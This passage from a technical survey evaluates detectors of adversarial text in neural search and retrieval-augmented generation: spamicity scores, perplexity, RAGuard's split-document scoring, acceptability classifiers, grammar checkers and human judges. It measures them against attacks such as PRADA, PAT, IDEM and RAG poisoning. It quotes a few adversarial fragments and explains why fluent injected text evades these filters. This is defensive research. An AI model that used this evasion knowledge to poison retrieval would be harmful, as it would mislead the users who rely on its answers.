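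At a threshold of 0.10, the score catches most passages from both attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that a lower threshold may cause more false positives, but they don't report how often the score flags unedited passages. Without that rate, readers can use the table to see which attack is easier to catch, but not to judge whether any of these thresholds is usable.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for PRADA on MS MARCO's full documents. At a threshold of 0.050, the score flagged fewer than 20% of PRADA's documents and more than 99% of those from a cruder attack that put many query words into the text. This threshold is a third of the values that suit passages and a thirteenth of the 0.65 that worked best on British web pages, so a spamicity threshold from one collection can't be reused on another. Length probably explains part of the difference, since a longer text has more repeated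 words, which raises the maximum it is measured against. The source of the IDF values may explain some of the rest.

### Results on the 2023 benchmark

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues supplies the missing false-positive rates, because it has an original for every adversarial passage. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the best accuracy on the training set. When they tuned on PAT's passages, the best threshold was 0.14. When they tuned on IDEM's, or on all three attacks together, it was 0.16. These are the results on the test set:

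| Test passages | Threshold | Originals flagged | Adversarial flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.14 | 39.0% | 35.1% | 48.1% |
| PRADA | 0.16 | 28.1% | 25.8% | 48.9% |
| PAT | 0.14 | 37.9% | 55.9% | 59.0% |
| PAT | 0.16 | 28.1% | 44.7% | 58.3% |
| IDEM | 0.14 | 38.9% | 78.4% | 69.8% |
| IDEM | 0.16 | 29.3% | 68.9% | 69.8% |
| All three | 0.14 | 38.6% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| All three | 0.16 | 28.5% | 46.9% | 59.2% |

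Overall accuracy is about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold of 0.16, the score misses more than half of the adversarial passages and flags more than a quarter of the originals. In a list of 1,000 unedited candidates, it would flag about 285.

Catching 86% of PAT's passages at a threshold of 0.10, as in the earlier test, is much less impressive than it looks, because that threshold must also flag many unedited passages. A threshold of 0.14 flags 38.6% of them, and a threshold of 0.10 must flag at least as many.

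IDEM is the easiest of the three attacks to detect with a keyword spam score. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that IDEM adds more of the query's keywords than the other attacks do. For human readers and grammar checkers, however, IDEM's sentences are the hardest to detect. A fluent sentence can still contain too many keywords, so counting them can improve a detector that checks grammar. But an accuracy of 69.8% is too low for the score to be used alone.

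At both thresholds, the score flags slightly fewer of PRADA's adversarial passages than of the originals, so its accuracy falls below 50%. Replacing a repeated word with a synonym makes the word counts more even, and it may remove a word that the passage shared with the query. When Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold on PRADA's own training passages, the best they could find was 0.36, which flagged fewer than 1% of either group and gave an accuracy of 50.0%.

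Chen and colleagues report only accuracy, but their results at three thresholds give three points on the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Joining the points with straight lines gives a rough AUC of 0.72 for IDEM, 0.60 for PAT and 0.48 for PRADA, so a different threshold would not make the score a reliable detector. Flagging low scores instead would gain almost nothing on PRADA and do badly on IDEM.

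These results weaken a common argument in papers about attacks, that a low OSD detection rate is evidence that edited documents look natural. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) uses OSD as one of four tests of naturalness, alongside a grammar checker, perplexity and human judges. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, use it in the same way for an attack that raises one document for a group of related queries. A low detection rate shows that an attack is subtler than keyword stuffing, but not that it is hard to detect. The score misses PRADA completely, yet a grammar checker finds errors in the wording PRADA leaves. Such comparisons should at least report how many of the unedited documents the score flags at the same threshold.

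### Does the score use the query?

It is uncertain exactly which score the later studies measured. The 2008 and 2009 definitions use the page's own keywords and no query. The PAT paper instead describes a detector that takes a passage together with a query and decides whether the pair's score is above the threshold. Liu and colleagues give no formula for this version.

The numerator could instead count only the query's words. Suppose the query is the single word with an IDF of 5 in the earlier example, and someone stuffs the page with it, changing the page's word counts from 4, 3 and 3 to 1, 8 and 1. Under the 2008 definition, spamicity falls from 0.43 to 0.23, so the stuffed page looks less like spam than the original. If only the query word counts in the numerator, spamicity rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

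Chen and colleagues used the code released with PAT, but they describe the result as a score for the document. It is unclear from the two papers whether that code also uses the query, so the version of the score behind the benchmark results remains unverified. Anyone reproducing or extending those results would need to check the code first.

The results suggest that the query was involved. At a threshold of 0.36, Chen and colleagues flagged only 0.7% of the originals. Under the 2008 formula, a text that repeats nothing scores 1, and a text with one repeated occurrence scores at least 0.5, with or without a logarithm. Almost every original would therefore need at least two repeated occurrences to stay below 0.36, which would be surprising in a collection of such short passages. A score that counts query words is also consistent with the strong response to IDEM, whose sentences are full of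 them, and with the finding that filtering by spamicity removes relevant passages far more often than other unedited ones. None of this is proof, because the code could differ from the published formula in some other way.

A search engine could calculate the page-only score once, when it indexes a page, and store the result. It would have to calculate the query-dependent score for every pair of query and candidate. This takes little compute compared with running a cross-encoder, but the query-dependent score measures much the same thing as BM25. Relevant pages also tend to contain the words of the query, so a high score is partly a sign that the page is a good answer.

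## Scoring documents by language-model perplexity

PRADA's synonyms fit poorly with the words around them, as when a phone review says that "the price lasts two days". A keyword count misses this, but a language model can measure it because it estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. Perplexity combines these estimates into one score for the whole text. Calculating it requires neither examples of manipulated documents nor the query.

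### The formula

Suppose a text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives token x_i the probability p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

If a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, their negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 1.39 and 3.00. These average 2.07, so the perplexity is exp(2.07), or 7.95, as if the model were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens each time. If someone replaces the third token with a clumsy synonym whose probability is only 0.001, the average rises to 3.45 and the perplexity to 31.6, about four times its original value.

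The effect is much weaker in a text of realistic length. The replacement adds 5.52 to the sum of the negative logarithms. In a 60-token passage, the formula divides this increase by 60 instead of four, so the perplexity rises by only about 10%. Doubling the perplexity would take eight such replacements. In a 1,200-token article, one replacement raises the perplexity by less than half a percent.

This calculation holds the other probabilities fixed. In practice, an odd word also makes the next few words harder to predict, so perplexity usually rises somewhat more than calculated. This may partly explain why PRADA, which could change up to 20 tokens, more than doubled the average perplexity of some passages in the IDEM paper's tests.

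Similarly, the longer a passage is, the less added text raises its perplexity. If a 60-token passage has a perplexity of 30 and an attacker adds an eight-token fragment that has a perplexity of 1,000 by itself, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 45. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many unmanipulated passages score that high.

### What else changes the score

Two language models can give the same passage very different scores, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 240 under both models, but one model splits the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 80. The averages are 4 and 3, which give perplexities of 54.6 and 20.1. The models' training data also differs. A model trained on more writing about a subject will usually predict text on that subject better, and it will do better still on a page that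 was in its training data. This may make detection look more accurate on old public collections such as MS MARCO, because the training data may include the original passages but not the edited ones. A perplexity threshold is therefore valid only for the model whose scores were used to set it.

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, because the model has little context for the first few tokens. Their scores also vary more, since one unusual name affects the average more. A single threshold for documents of mixed lengths will therefore flag too many short passages.

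Subject matter also has a large effect. A washing machine parts list has high perplexity because it is full of codes that no model could predict, while a standard privacy notice is almost entirely predictable. Yet the parts list is the better result for someone searching for a part number. Spelling mistakes, slang and non-native phrasing also raise perplexity without making a page less relevant.

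### Nonsense and fluent text

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), Song, Rush and Shmatikov tested perplexity as a filter before any of the three attacks in the 2023 benchmark existed. They generated texts, some nonsensical and some fluent, that were unrelated to a query but that a neural model scored as similar to it. For retrieval, they inserted them into newspaper articles that a neural re-ranker had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. The nonsensical texts moved about half of the articles into the top ten. The fluent texts moved 12.3% into the top ten and 60.6% into the top hundred.

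They then used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to measure the perplexity of the generated texts and of real text. For each kind of generated text, they set a perplexity threshold that would remove 90% of it and checked how much real text it would also remove. They did this for retrieval and for other tasks that involve comparing texts. One kind of generated text was still nonsense but had lower perplexity than the rest.

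| Source of the real text | Real text lost: nonsense | Real text lost: low-perplexity nonsense | Real text lost: fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles for retrieval | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Questions from Quora | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| News articles for summarising | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Chat replies | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| Paraphrase sentence pairs | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |

Perplexity is an excellent filter for plain nonsense. Filtering out fluent manipulated text in the retrieval task, however, also removes 13.7% of the real text, or 137 real passages in a list of 1,000. Lowering the detection rate to 80% reduces this loss only to 10.9%. The middle column shows a weakness of perplexity itself, since text can be predictable and still make no sense.

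In the last two results for fluent text, the perplexity filter did worse than chance at this threshold. Removing texts at random until 90% of the generated ones were caught would also remove 90% of the real ones, but the perplexity filter removed 93.8% and 94.9% of them. Much of the generated text was more predictable to GPT-2 than the real text was, and this reversal became more important once attackers had better language models.

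Two years later, the PAT paper compared perplexities on TREC DL 2019 passages, again using GPT-2. Phrases that PAT produced without its fluency and coherence constraints had much higher perplexity than real passages. With the constraints, the two distributions overlapped heavily, so a strict threshold would remove many real passages and a loose one would miss many of the phrases.

Both tests scored the generated text by itself. A search engine receives the whole page with no indication of which words someone added, so it has to score them together with the surrounding text.

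### Results on the 2023 benchmark

Chen and colleagues scored whole passages, also with GPT-2. As with spamicity, they tuned the threshold on the training set, first for each attack and then for all three together. The best threshold was 24.3 for IDEM, 35.0 for PAT, 55.9 for PRADA and 44.0 for the combined set. These are the results on the test passages:

| Threshold | Originals flagged | PRADA flagged | PAT flagged | IDEM flagged | Overall accuracy |
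|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.3 | 57.5% | 88.9% | 74.8% | 62.4% | 58.8% |
| 35.0 | 38.1% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| 44.0 | 26.5% | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 61.4% |
| 55.9 | 16.8% | 69.8% | 31.5% | 17.2% | 61.1% |

Overall accuracy stays close to 60% across the thresholds. Raising the threshold from 24.3 to 55.9 cuts the share of originals flagged from 57.5% to 16.8%, but the share of IDEM's passages flagged falls even more, from 62.4% to 17.2%.

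At a perplexity threshold of 44.0, accuracy was 74.5% on PRADA, 59.7% on PAT and 50.8% on IDEM. PRADA is the easiest to detect because its substitutions are scattered through the passage and many of them are slightly wrong. PAT affects only one short phrase, and averaging over the rest of the passage weakens its effect on perplexity. IDEM's sentence is about as predictable as the text around it, so the filter flags IDEM's passages at nearly the same rate as originals at every threshold.

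Joining the four points with straight lines, as for spamicity, gives a rough AUC of 0.78 for PRADA, 0.63 for PAT and 0.52 for IDEM. Spamicity's were 0.48, 0.60 and 0.72. Each score does best on the attack that the other does worst on, which is an argument for combining them, though neither does well on PAT.

Ordinary web passages also vary widely in perplexity. In the column for originals, more than half have a GPT-2 perplexity above 24.3, and about one in six is above 55.9. The passage in the earlier example, which went from 30 to 45 when someone added a fragment of gibberish, would still be more predictable than about a quarter of the untouched passages. Chen and colleagues say this overlap between original and manipulated passages probably explains the poor results.

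In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with three adversarial passages, a threshold of 44.0 would catch one or two of them and flag about 264 originals, so only about one flag in 180 would be correct. Even for PRADA alone, where the filter works best, only about one flag in 120 would be correct.

### Text written by language models

More recent evidence comes mostly from research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer from them. An attacker can try to change the answer by adding a document to the collection. The document has to rank highly to be retrieved, so the attack is partly a ranking attack, although its final target is the model that writes the answer.

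In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied documents designed to make such a system give fluent answers that tell the user nothing. They used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to compare the perplexity of these documents with that of the ordinary passages the system retrieved. They made the comparison on three collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one passage) and FiQA (financial questions). After removing duplicates, they had 236 to 275 adversarial documents and 477 to 495 ordinary ones for each collection.

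| Collection | Average perplexity, ordinary | Average perplexity, adversarial | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The averages are a poor guide to the AUCs. On Natural Questions, the ordinary passages have more than twice the average perplexity of the adversarial documents, yet the adversarial document has the higher perplexity in slightly more than half of all pairs (AUC 0.548). This is because a few ordinary passages have very high perplexities, which raise the average without affecting most comparisons. The standard deviation was 101.1 for the ordinary passages and 2.1 for the adversarial documents. On HotpotQA, the averages are almost equal, yet the AUC is the highest of the three.

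Papers on attacks often report only average perplexities as evidence that their documents look natural. For example, the edited passages from CRAFT and EMPRA had slightly lower averages than the originals. Averages don't show how well a threshold can separate two groups of documents, which can be partly separable when their averages are the same and almost inseparable when their averages are very different. Judging a detector requires the AUC or the full distributions.

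An AUC also gives the average position of the adversarial documents among the ordinary ones. On Natural Questions, an adversarial document is on average more perplexing than 55% of ordinary passages. On HotpotQA, the figure is 76%, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that any threshold low enough to catch the attack there would also flag many legitimate passages. On FiQA, the figure is 20%, so the usual filter, which removes the least predictable texts, would remove ordinary passages first.

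Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, also found that perplexity consistently failed to separate clean passages from those injected to mislead automated fact-checkers. A measure of how many word sequences two texts share failed too. In their examples, an older attack produced a sentence about vaccines with the wrong words in it, while theirs produced an invented news-agency report about a well-known film. Perplexity doesn't expose the report because it doesn't measure truth, and every sentence in the report is ordinary English.

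A filter that removes high-perplexity text will tend to remove people's writing and keep text generated by language models. A language model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns a fairly high probability, and perplexity is low when the scoring model also assigns those tokens a high probability. The scoring model usually does, because different language models learn from similar text. People's writing is less predictable because they mention personal details, leave out words, change the subject and use abbreviations that only their colleagues know.

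Zhang and colleagues scored documents with Llama-2-7B, which was also one of the three models used in generating the adversarial documents. This may have exaggerated the effect, because a model is likely to assign especially low perplexity to its own wording. A different scorer might give less extreme results, though it would probably still assign lower perplexity to fluent generated text than to informal writing.

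Flipping the threshold to remove documents with unusually low perplexity would raise the AUC from 0.197 to 0.803 on FiQA but lower it from 0.760 to 0.240 on HotpotQA. The attack was the same on both, so an operator would need labelled examples from a collection to know which direction to use. Even on FiQA, a threshold low enough to catch only half of the adversarial documents would also remove very roughly a fifth of the ordinary passages. Zhang and colleagues expect these passages to be the most reliable ones. They don't measure reliability, but the concern is reasonable because careful editing makes text more predictable and official guidance often uses standard phrases.

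Flipping the threshold also turns the filter largely into a detector of machine-written text, like the commercial detector in the GEO-Flag tests. Many legitimate pages now contain such text.

Using two thresholds, one at each end of the range, doesn't solve the problem either. Filtering out the most predictable 5% and the least predictable 5% of ordinary passages would wrongly remove 100 ordinary passages from a list of 1,000. On Natural Questions, it would catch almost none of the adversarial documents, because their scores are tightly grouped near the middle of the ordinary range. A second threshold adds false positives and helps only if adversarial documents have extreme scores.

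These results may not carry over to edited documents. Both papers inject new passages, so a language model wrote most or all of the text being scored, and there is no original version to compare it with. The AUC therefore reflects every difference between the generated documents and the ordinary ones, including differences in style and length unrelated to manipulation.

An edited page keeps most of its human wording, which weakens both the usual signal and the reversed one. Suppose an attacker adds a fluent 15-token sentence with a perplexity of 12 to the 60-token passage with a perplexity of 30. The perplexity of the whole passage falls to 25. The drop is clear when both versions are available, but a score of 25 is not unusual for a detector given only the edited version. For an edit like this, the AUC should be closer to 0.5 than to 0.2, which is consistent with the rough figure of 0.52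 for IDEM.

### Scoring a document in two halves

If an edit affects only part of a document, comparing the parts may reveal it. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called RAGuard, which splits each retrieved text into two chunks, either roughly in the middle or at a punctuation mark, and scores them separately.

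Their score f is the average negative log-probability, which is the perplexity formula without the exponential. From the two values they calculate a difference and a maximum:

PD = f(first chunk) − f(second chunk)

PM = the larger of f(first chunk) and f(second chunk)

Without the exponential, PD depends on the ratio between the chunks' perplexities. Chunks with perplexities of 60 and 30 have a PD of 0.69, and so do chunks with perplexities of 20 and 10. With the exponential, the differences would be 30 and 10, so difficult texts would get large differences more easily. Leaving out the exponential doesn't affect which texts have the highest PM.

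The earlier example shows the benefit. Adding eight tokens of gibberish to the start of the 60-token passage raised its perplexity from 30 to 45. Splitting the new text into halves of 34 tokens gives perplexities of about 68 and 30. PD is 0.83, twice the 0.41 increase in the average negative log-probability of the whole text.

Halving the text also makes the scores noisier, because each average covers fewer tokens, so the larger number isn't an advantage in itself. The main benefit is that each document is compared with itself. A page about organic chemistry has high perplexity in both halves, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of the subject.

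Some unmanipulated pages also have very different halves. A recipe often starts with a chatty introduction and ends with a list of quantities, and a news story may end with a standard paragraph about the publisher. PD also misses attacks that damage the whole text evenly, as PRADA's scattered synonyms might. Cheng and colleagues added PM to catch such attacks, which leave both chunks with bad scores and little difference between them.

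RAGuard sets its thresholds by scoring a random sample of texts from the collection. It flags a retrieved text if its PD is in the top or bottom α of the sample's values or its PM is in the top α. This needs no examples of attacks, and the thresholds adjust automatically to a new collection or language model, unlike a fixed value such as 44.0. But the sample only controls how many ordinary texts the detector flags, so it can't be used to estimate how many adversarial texts the detector catches.

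Cheng and colleagues use an α of 2.5% as an example. At that setting, the PD rule cuts off 2.5% of texts at each end, so it should remove about 5% of benign texts, rather than the maximum of 2.5% they expect. The PM test can remove up to another 2.5%. In a list of 1,000 ordinary candidates, the two tests would remove between 50 and 75. The loss could be greater for a technical query, because the thresholds come from the whole collection and the candidates would be harder to predict than a random sample.

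Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on five datasets, including Natural Questions and MS MARCO, against four existing attacks and two that they designed to evade it. They report that scoring the whole text was ineffective, but splitting it into two chunks was enough. They also report that RAGuard as a whole was highly effective at identifying the injected texts, including those from the two evasive attacks. This result can't be attributed to perplexity alone, because RAGuard also removes texts unusually similar to the query.

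Two of the datasets also contained texts that a language model had rewritten. These help check whether a detector wrongly flags a text just because a machine reworded it. But each collection had only 5,000 of them, about 0.2% of the Natural Questions collection and 0.06% of the MS MARCO one. If the retrieved texts reflected those proportions, very few would have tested the detector for this error.

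The theoretical analysis is too optimistic because it multiplies the rates at which the separate tests miss injected texts, which is correct only if the tests fail independently. By that calculation, two tests that each miss half would together miss at most a quarter. But PD and PM come from the same two numbers, and a fluent text can pass both. If both tests missed the same half of the injected texts, that half would get through.

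Chunk-wise scoring works best on documents with two mismatched parts, such as a passage with a garbled phrase at the start. A document written entirely by a language model will often have two equally predictable halves, which give a PD near zero and a low PM. Since the PM test flags only high values, documents like those on FiQA, where whole-text perplexity had an AUC of 0.197, would probably pass both tests.

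## Scoring documents by linguistic acceptability

Linguistic acceptability is a classifier's estimate of whether a text is proper English, whatever its subject. It tests form more directly than perplexity, which depends on how predictable a text is, because a predictable text can still be badly formed. Calculating it doesn't require the query, and examples of manipulated documents are needed only to choose a threshold.

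### The training sentences

The classifier learns from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of more than 10,000 English sentences that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2019). The sentences come from books and articles on linguistics, where linguists make up examples to show where a rule of grammar applies and mark the ones that speakers would reject. Each sentence's label, acceptable or unacceptable, is the linguist's original judgment.

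For example, a textbook might contrast "She gave the library a piano" with "She donated the library a piano". The second sentence is spelled correctly and its meaning is clear, but many English speakers would find it wrong. A classifier has to learn distinctions this fine to do well on CoLA.

### From a text to a score

The detector that Chen and colleagues tested uses RoBERTa, a neural network that first learns English by filling in hidden words in a very large amount of text. Further training on CoLA teaches it to output two numbers for any text, z_a for "acceptable" and z_u for "unacceptable". A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

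score = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_a) + exp(z_u))

If z_a is 1.9 and z_u is 0.4, the score is 6.69 / (6.69 + 1.49), or 0.82. The detector flags a text that scores below the threshold. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the text is acceptable, not how grammatical the text is.

One fault is enough to make a CoLA sentence unacceptable, so the classifier may have learned to give a low score to any text that contains a fault. Unlike perplexity, its score is not an average over the words of the text.

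### Where it disagrees with perplexity

Two made-up sentences show the difference:

- "The heron audited the marmalade." The grammar is perfect, so acceptability should be high. Perplexity should also be high, because hardly anyone has written about herons auditing anything.
- "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." The verb should be "are", so acceptability should be low. Perplexity should be fairly low, because every word is common and the sentence describes an ordinary situation.

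Perplexity and acceptability scores can also conflict on real attacks. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives manipulated versions of a passage about prenatal vitamins. PAT's version begins with the fragment "no, if anyone could even take preca". It has a perplexity of 33.8, but the acceptability classifier rejects it. GPT-4's version is wordy and has a higher perplexity, 49.7, but the classifier accepts it. A perplexity threshold between these values would flag GPT-4's grammatical version and miss PAT's ungrammatical one.

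Linguistic acceptability doesn't measure truth. IDEM's version of one document opens with the confused and misleading claim that "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins", but it has low perplexity and the classifier labels it acceptable.

### Linguists' examples and web passages

CoLA's sentences are short, complete and carefully spelled, apart from any fault that a linguist wanted to show, whereas web passages are often none of these. For example, even before any attack, the passage about the French and Indian War that Liu and colleagues used to demonstrate PAT contains "the the", a sentence missing its first letter, and the same long statement twice. An acceptability classifier could correctly judge this passage unacceptable even though nobody has manipulated it.

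Much useful web text, such as ingredient lists, product specifications and addresses, doesn't consist of sentences. "Mon–Fri 9–5, closed holidays" is a good answer to a question about opening hours, but it has no verb. A classifier trained on CoLA doesn't learn how to score such text, so its scores may be close to arbitrary.

A classifier trained on single sentences also can't learn whether two sentences belong together. A question about volcanoes followed by a statement about the Stamp Act can be perfectly grammatical, but any reader would notice the change of subject.

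Scoring each sentence separately and using the lowest score would match the classifier's training more closely, but it would produce more false positives on longer passages. A classifier that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary sentences would reject about 23% of ordinary five-sentence passages, assuming the errors were independent. Software would also have to find the sentence boundaries, which is difficult in text as damaged as the passage about the war.

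### Results on the 2023 benchmark

Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold on the training set, as they did for the other scores. The best value was 0.62 for PRADA, 0.64 for PAT, 0.78 for IDEM and 0.67 for all three together. These are the results on the test passages:

| Threshold | Originals flagged | PRADA flagged | PAT flagged | IDEM flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 21.6% | 83.2% | 82.1% | 38.8% | 73.0% |
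| 0.64 | 23.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% | 40.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.67 | 26.2% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.78 | 39.6% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 58.6% | 71.1% |

The table's figure for PRADA at a threshold of 0.67 is corrected to about 87.5%. Chen and colleagues print 85.8%, but their accuracy for PRADA and their total for all attacks both imply the higher figure.

At a threshold of 0.67, accuracy is 80.9% on PRADA, 80.3% on PAT and 58.7% on IDEM. Overall accuracy is 73.1%, compared with 61.4% for perplexity and 59.2% for spamicity. The improvement over perplexity comes from catching more attacks. At a perplexity threshold of 44.0, the two scores flag almost the same share of originals, but acceptability catches 72.4% of the adversarial passages and perplexity 49.3%.

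PAT accounts for much of the difference. Perplexity detected 45.4% of PAT passages and acceptability detected 86.6%, as one would expect if a single broken phrase can lower the acceptability of a whole passage.

The threshold has little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the number of false positives. Raising it from 0.62 to 0.78 catches another 14 in every 100 adversarial passages but also flags another 18 in every 100 originals. These changes nearly cancel out in the overall accuracy, but the share of originals wrongly flagged almost doubles.

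Joining the four points with straight lines, as for the other scores, gives a rough AUC of 0.84 for PRADA, 0.84 for PAT and 0.60 for IDEM. Spamicity is still better on IDEM, with an AUC of 0.72. A detector that combined the two scores by flagging any passage with either low acceptability or high spamicity would wrongly flag at least 28.5% of the original passages at the thresholds tuned on all three attacks, and up to 54.7% if no original were flagged by both scores.

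Even when used alone, acceptability scoring flags far too many ordinary passages. In a list of 1,000 candidates that includes one passage from each of the three attacks, a threshold of 0.67 would catch about two of the attack passages but also flag about 261 original ones, so only about one flag in 120 would be correct.

### Why it beat classifiers trained on one attack

Chen and colleagues also trained 12 BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, each on examples of a single attack, and tested them on all three attacks. Ten had lower overall accuracy than the acceptability detector with its threshold tuned on the same attack. The other two were trained on IDEM's passages with the query included and reached 74.2% and 73.0%, compared with 71.1% for the acceptability detector.

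A model trained on linguists' examples can beat models trained on real attacks, mostly because a classifier trained on one attack tends to miss the others. A classifier that learned one of the three attacks perfectly, missed the other two completely and never flagged an original would get all of the originals and a third of the adversarial passages right. Since the test set is half originals, its accuracy would be 50% + 16.7% = 66.7%. Most of the single-attack classifiers scored close to this. The acceptability detector makes many more mistakes on originals, but it catches a large share of two attacks and some of the third.

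Scoring by linguistic acceptability catches both PRADA and PAT because both attacks produce bad English, though in different ways. PRADA substitutes words, for example changing "supplements you are taking" to "supplements you are took", while PAT puts a meaningless phrase at the start of a passage. A classifier trained only on PRADA can succeed by learning what PRADA's substitutions look like, which doesn't help it detect PAT. By contrast, the acceptability threshold tuned on PRADA gave 80.5% accuracy on PAT, almost identical to the 80.6% from tuning on PAT itself.

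This advantage would disappear if attacks no longer introduced grammatical errors. If all three attacks in the test had been as fluent as IDEM, the acceptability detector's accuracy would have been about 59%, while a classifier trained on one of the three would still have reached about 67%. Chen and colleagues describe the acceptability detector as more reliable against unknown attacks, but the evidence supports this only for unknown attacks that introduce grammatical errors.

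Most of the single-attack classifiers flag very few originals. This is their main strength, but accuracy on an even mix also doesn't reflect it. In the list of 1,000 candidates, the RoBERTa classifier trained on PAT without the query would flag about one adversarial passage and about two originals.

### Documents written by language models

Bigdeli and colleagues applied the same acceptability classifier to 32 documents from each attack in the EMPRA paper. One attack used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to rewrite each passage so that it would rank higher.

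| Documents | Average score | Rejected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.73 | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 0.66 | 16% |
| IDEM | 0.64 | 28% |
| EMPRA | 0.61 | 28% |
| Query added | 0.46 | 53% |
| PAT | 0.43 | 53% |
| PRADA | 0.40 | 69% |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.20 | 94% |

The classifier rejected five of GPT-4's 32 documents and seven of the 32 originals. With so few documents, GPT-4's true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 32%, so the test doesn't show that its documents look better than ordinary ones. But this classifier is unlikely to catch most of them. It rejected nine documents each from EMPRA and IDEM, which is also too close to the number of originals rejected to be useful for detection.

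Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the documents from these three attacks are linguistically acceptable. For the originals, the figure is 78%.

On the full set of targets, GPT-4 also raised the lowest-ranked passages by an average of 873.8 places and brought 28.7% of them into the top ten. EMPRA brought 64.9% into the top ten, but an attacker who only asked a language model to rewrite a page would still have evaded the acceptability classifier.

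More recent results are similar. The version of CRAFT that matched the originals' average acceptability used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Bigdeli and colleagues calculated that average over all of its target documents on MS MARCO queries. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), which introduced AttChain, reports that the perplexities of documents written with a GPT model overlap heavily with those of the originals. It suggests trying detectors of machine-written text instead. These detectors would face the problem seen in the GEO-Flag tests.

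Newer language models are unlikely to make more grammatical mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, so an acceptability filter will tend to favour machine-written text over human writing, as a perplexity filter does.

### Grammar checkers

A grammar checker looks for specific errors and can explain each one, which makes its output easier to check than a single score. Liu and colleagues ran PAT's passages through two commercial checkers, Grammarly and Chegg Writing:

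| Passages | Grammarly issues | Chegg Writing issues |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 77 | 39 |
| PAT, both constraints | 98 | 59 |
| PAT, neither constraint | 118 | 72 |
| Query added | 132 | 71 |

Liu and colleagues call these figures averages, but they are probably totals, because 77 errors in a short passage is implausible. If they cover 50 passages, like the paper's other tests, the originals have about 1.5 Grammarly issues each, close to the 1.80 in the IDEM paper.

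Adding the query caused more Grammarly issues than adding PAT's nonsense phrases, probably because people type queries without capital letters or question marks and Grammarly's count includes punctuation. The students in the same study found the queries very fluent but gave the phrases PAT produced without constraints only 2.68 out of 5. A high error count can therefore come from trivial faults that a reader would ignore.

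Grammar checkers also barely distinguish PAT from IDEM. Chen and colleagues found 2.40 errors per document for PAT and 2.31 for IDEM, yet the acceptability classifier flags PAT's passages about twice as often as IDEM's. A phrase can be meaningless and still contain few errors that a checker can correct.

In the EMPRA paper, GPT-4's documents averaged 87.0 on Grammarly's overall quality score, compared with 83.2 for the originals and 51.7 for PRADA's. GPT-4 probably corrected mistakes in the original passages.

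The results of these tests don't include how many original documents a given error threshold would flag, so they can't show whether a grammar checker would work as a detector. Commercial checkers can also change or disappear. Grammarly discontinued its software kit for developers in January 2024, and Bigdeli and colleagues had to submit documents through its website.

### Human readers

Three of the attack papers asked people to decide whether documents looked normal. This table gives the share judged normal in each study:

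| Documents | PAT paper | IDEM paper | EMPRA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Not tested | 69% | 50% |
| Query added | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| PRADA | Not tested | 45% | 42% |
| Brittle-BERT | Not tested | 50% | 47% |
| PAT | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| IDEM | Not tested | 64% or 78% | 63% |
| EMPRA | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | Not tested | 64% |

The PAT paper used three annotators and 50 samples per method, while the other two used two annotators per document and 32 samples. Given sampling error alone, the true rate behind PAT's 70% could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. Liu and colleagues included no original documents, so their study can't show whether 70% is close to the rate for ordinary text or well below it.

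The results for adding the query range from 10% to 50%, and chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The studies used different passages, readers and instructions, so a percentage from one can't serve as a benchmark for another.

Agreement between annotators was also often poor. It is usually measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.67 in the PAT paper, but only 0.29 for the originals in the EMPRA paper and 0.01 for Brittle-BERT's documents. Brittle-BERT adds strings such as "aanatnat anyone canva taking 167", yet the annotators judged nearly half of its documents normal, while the acceptability classifier rejected 94% of them.

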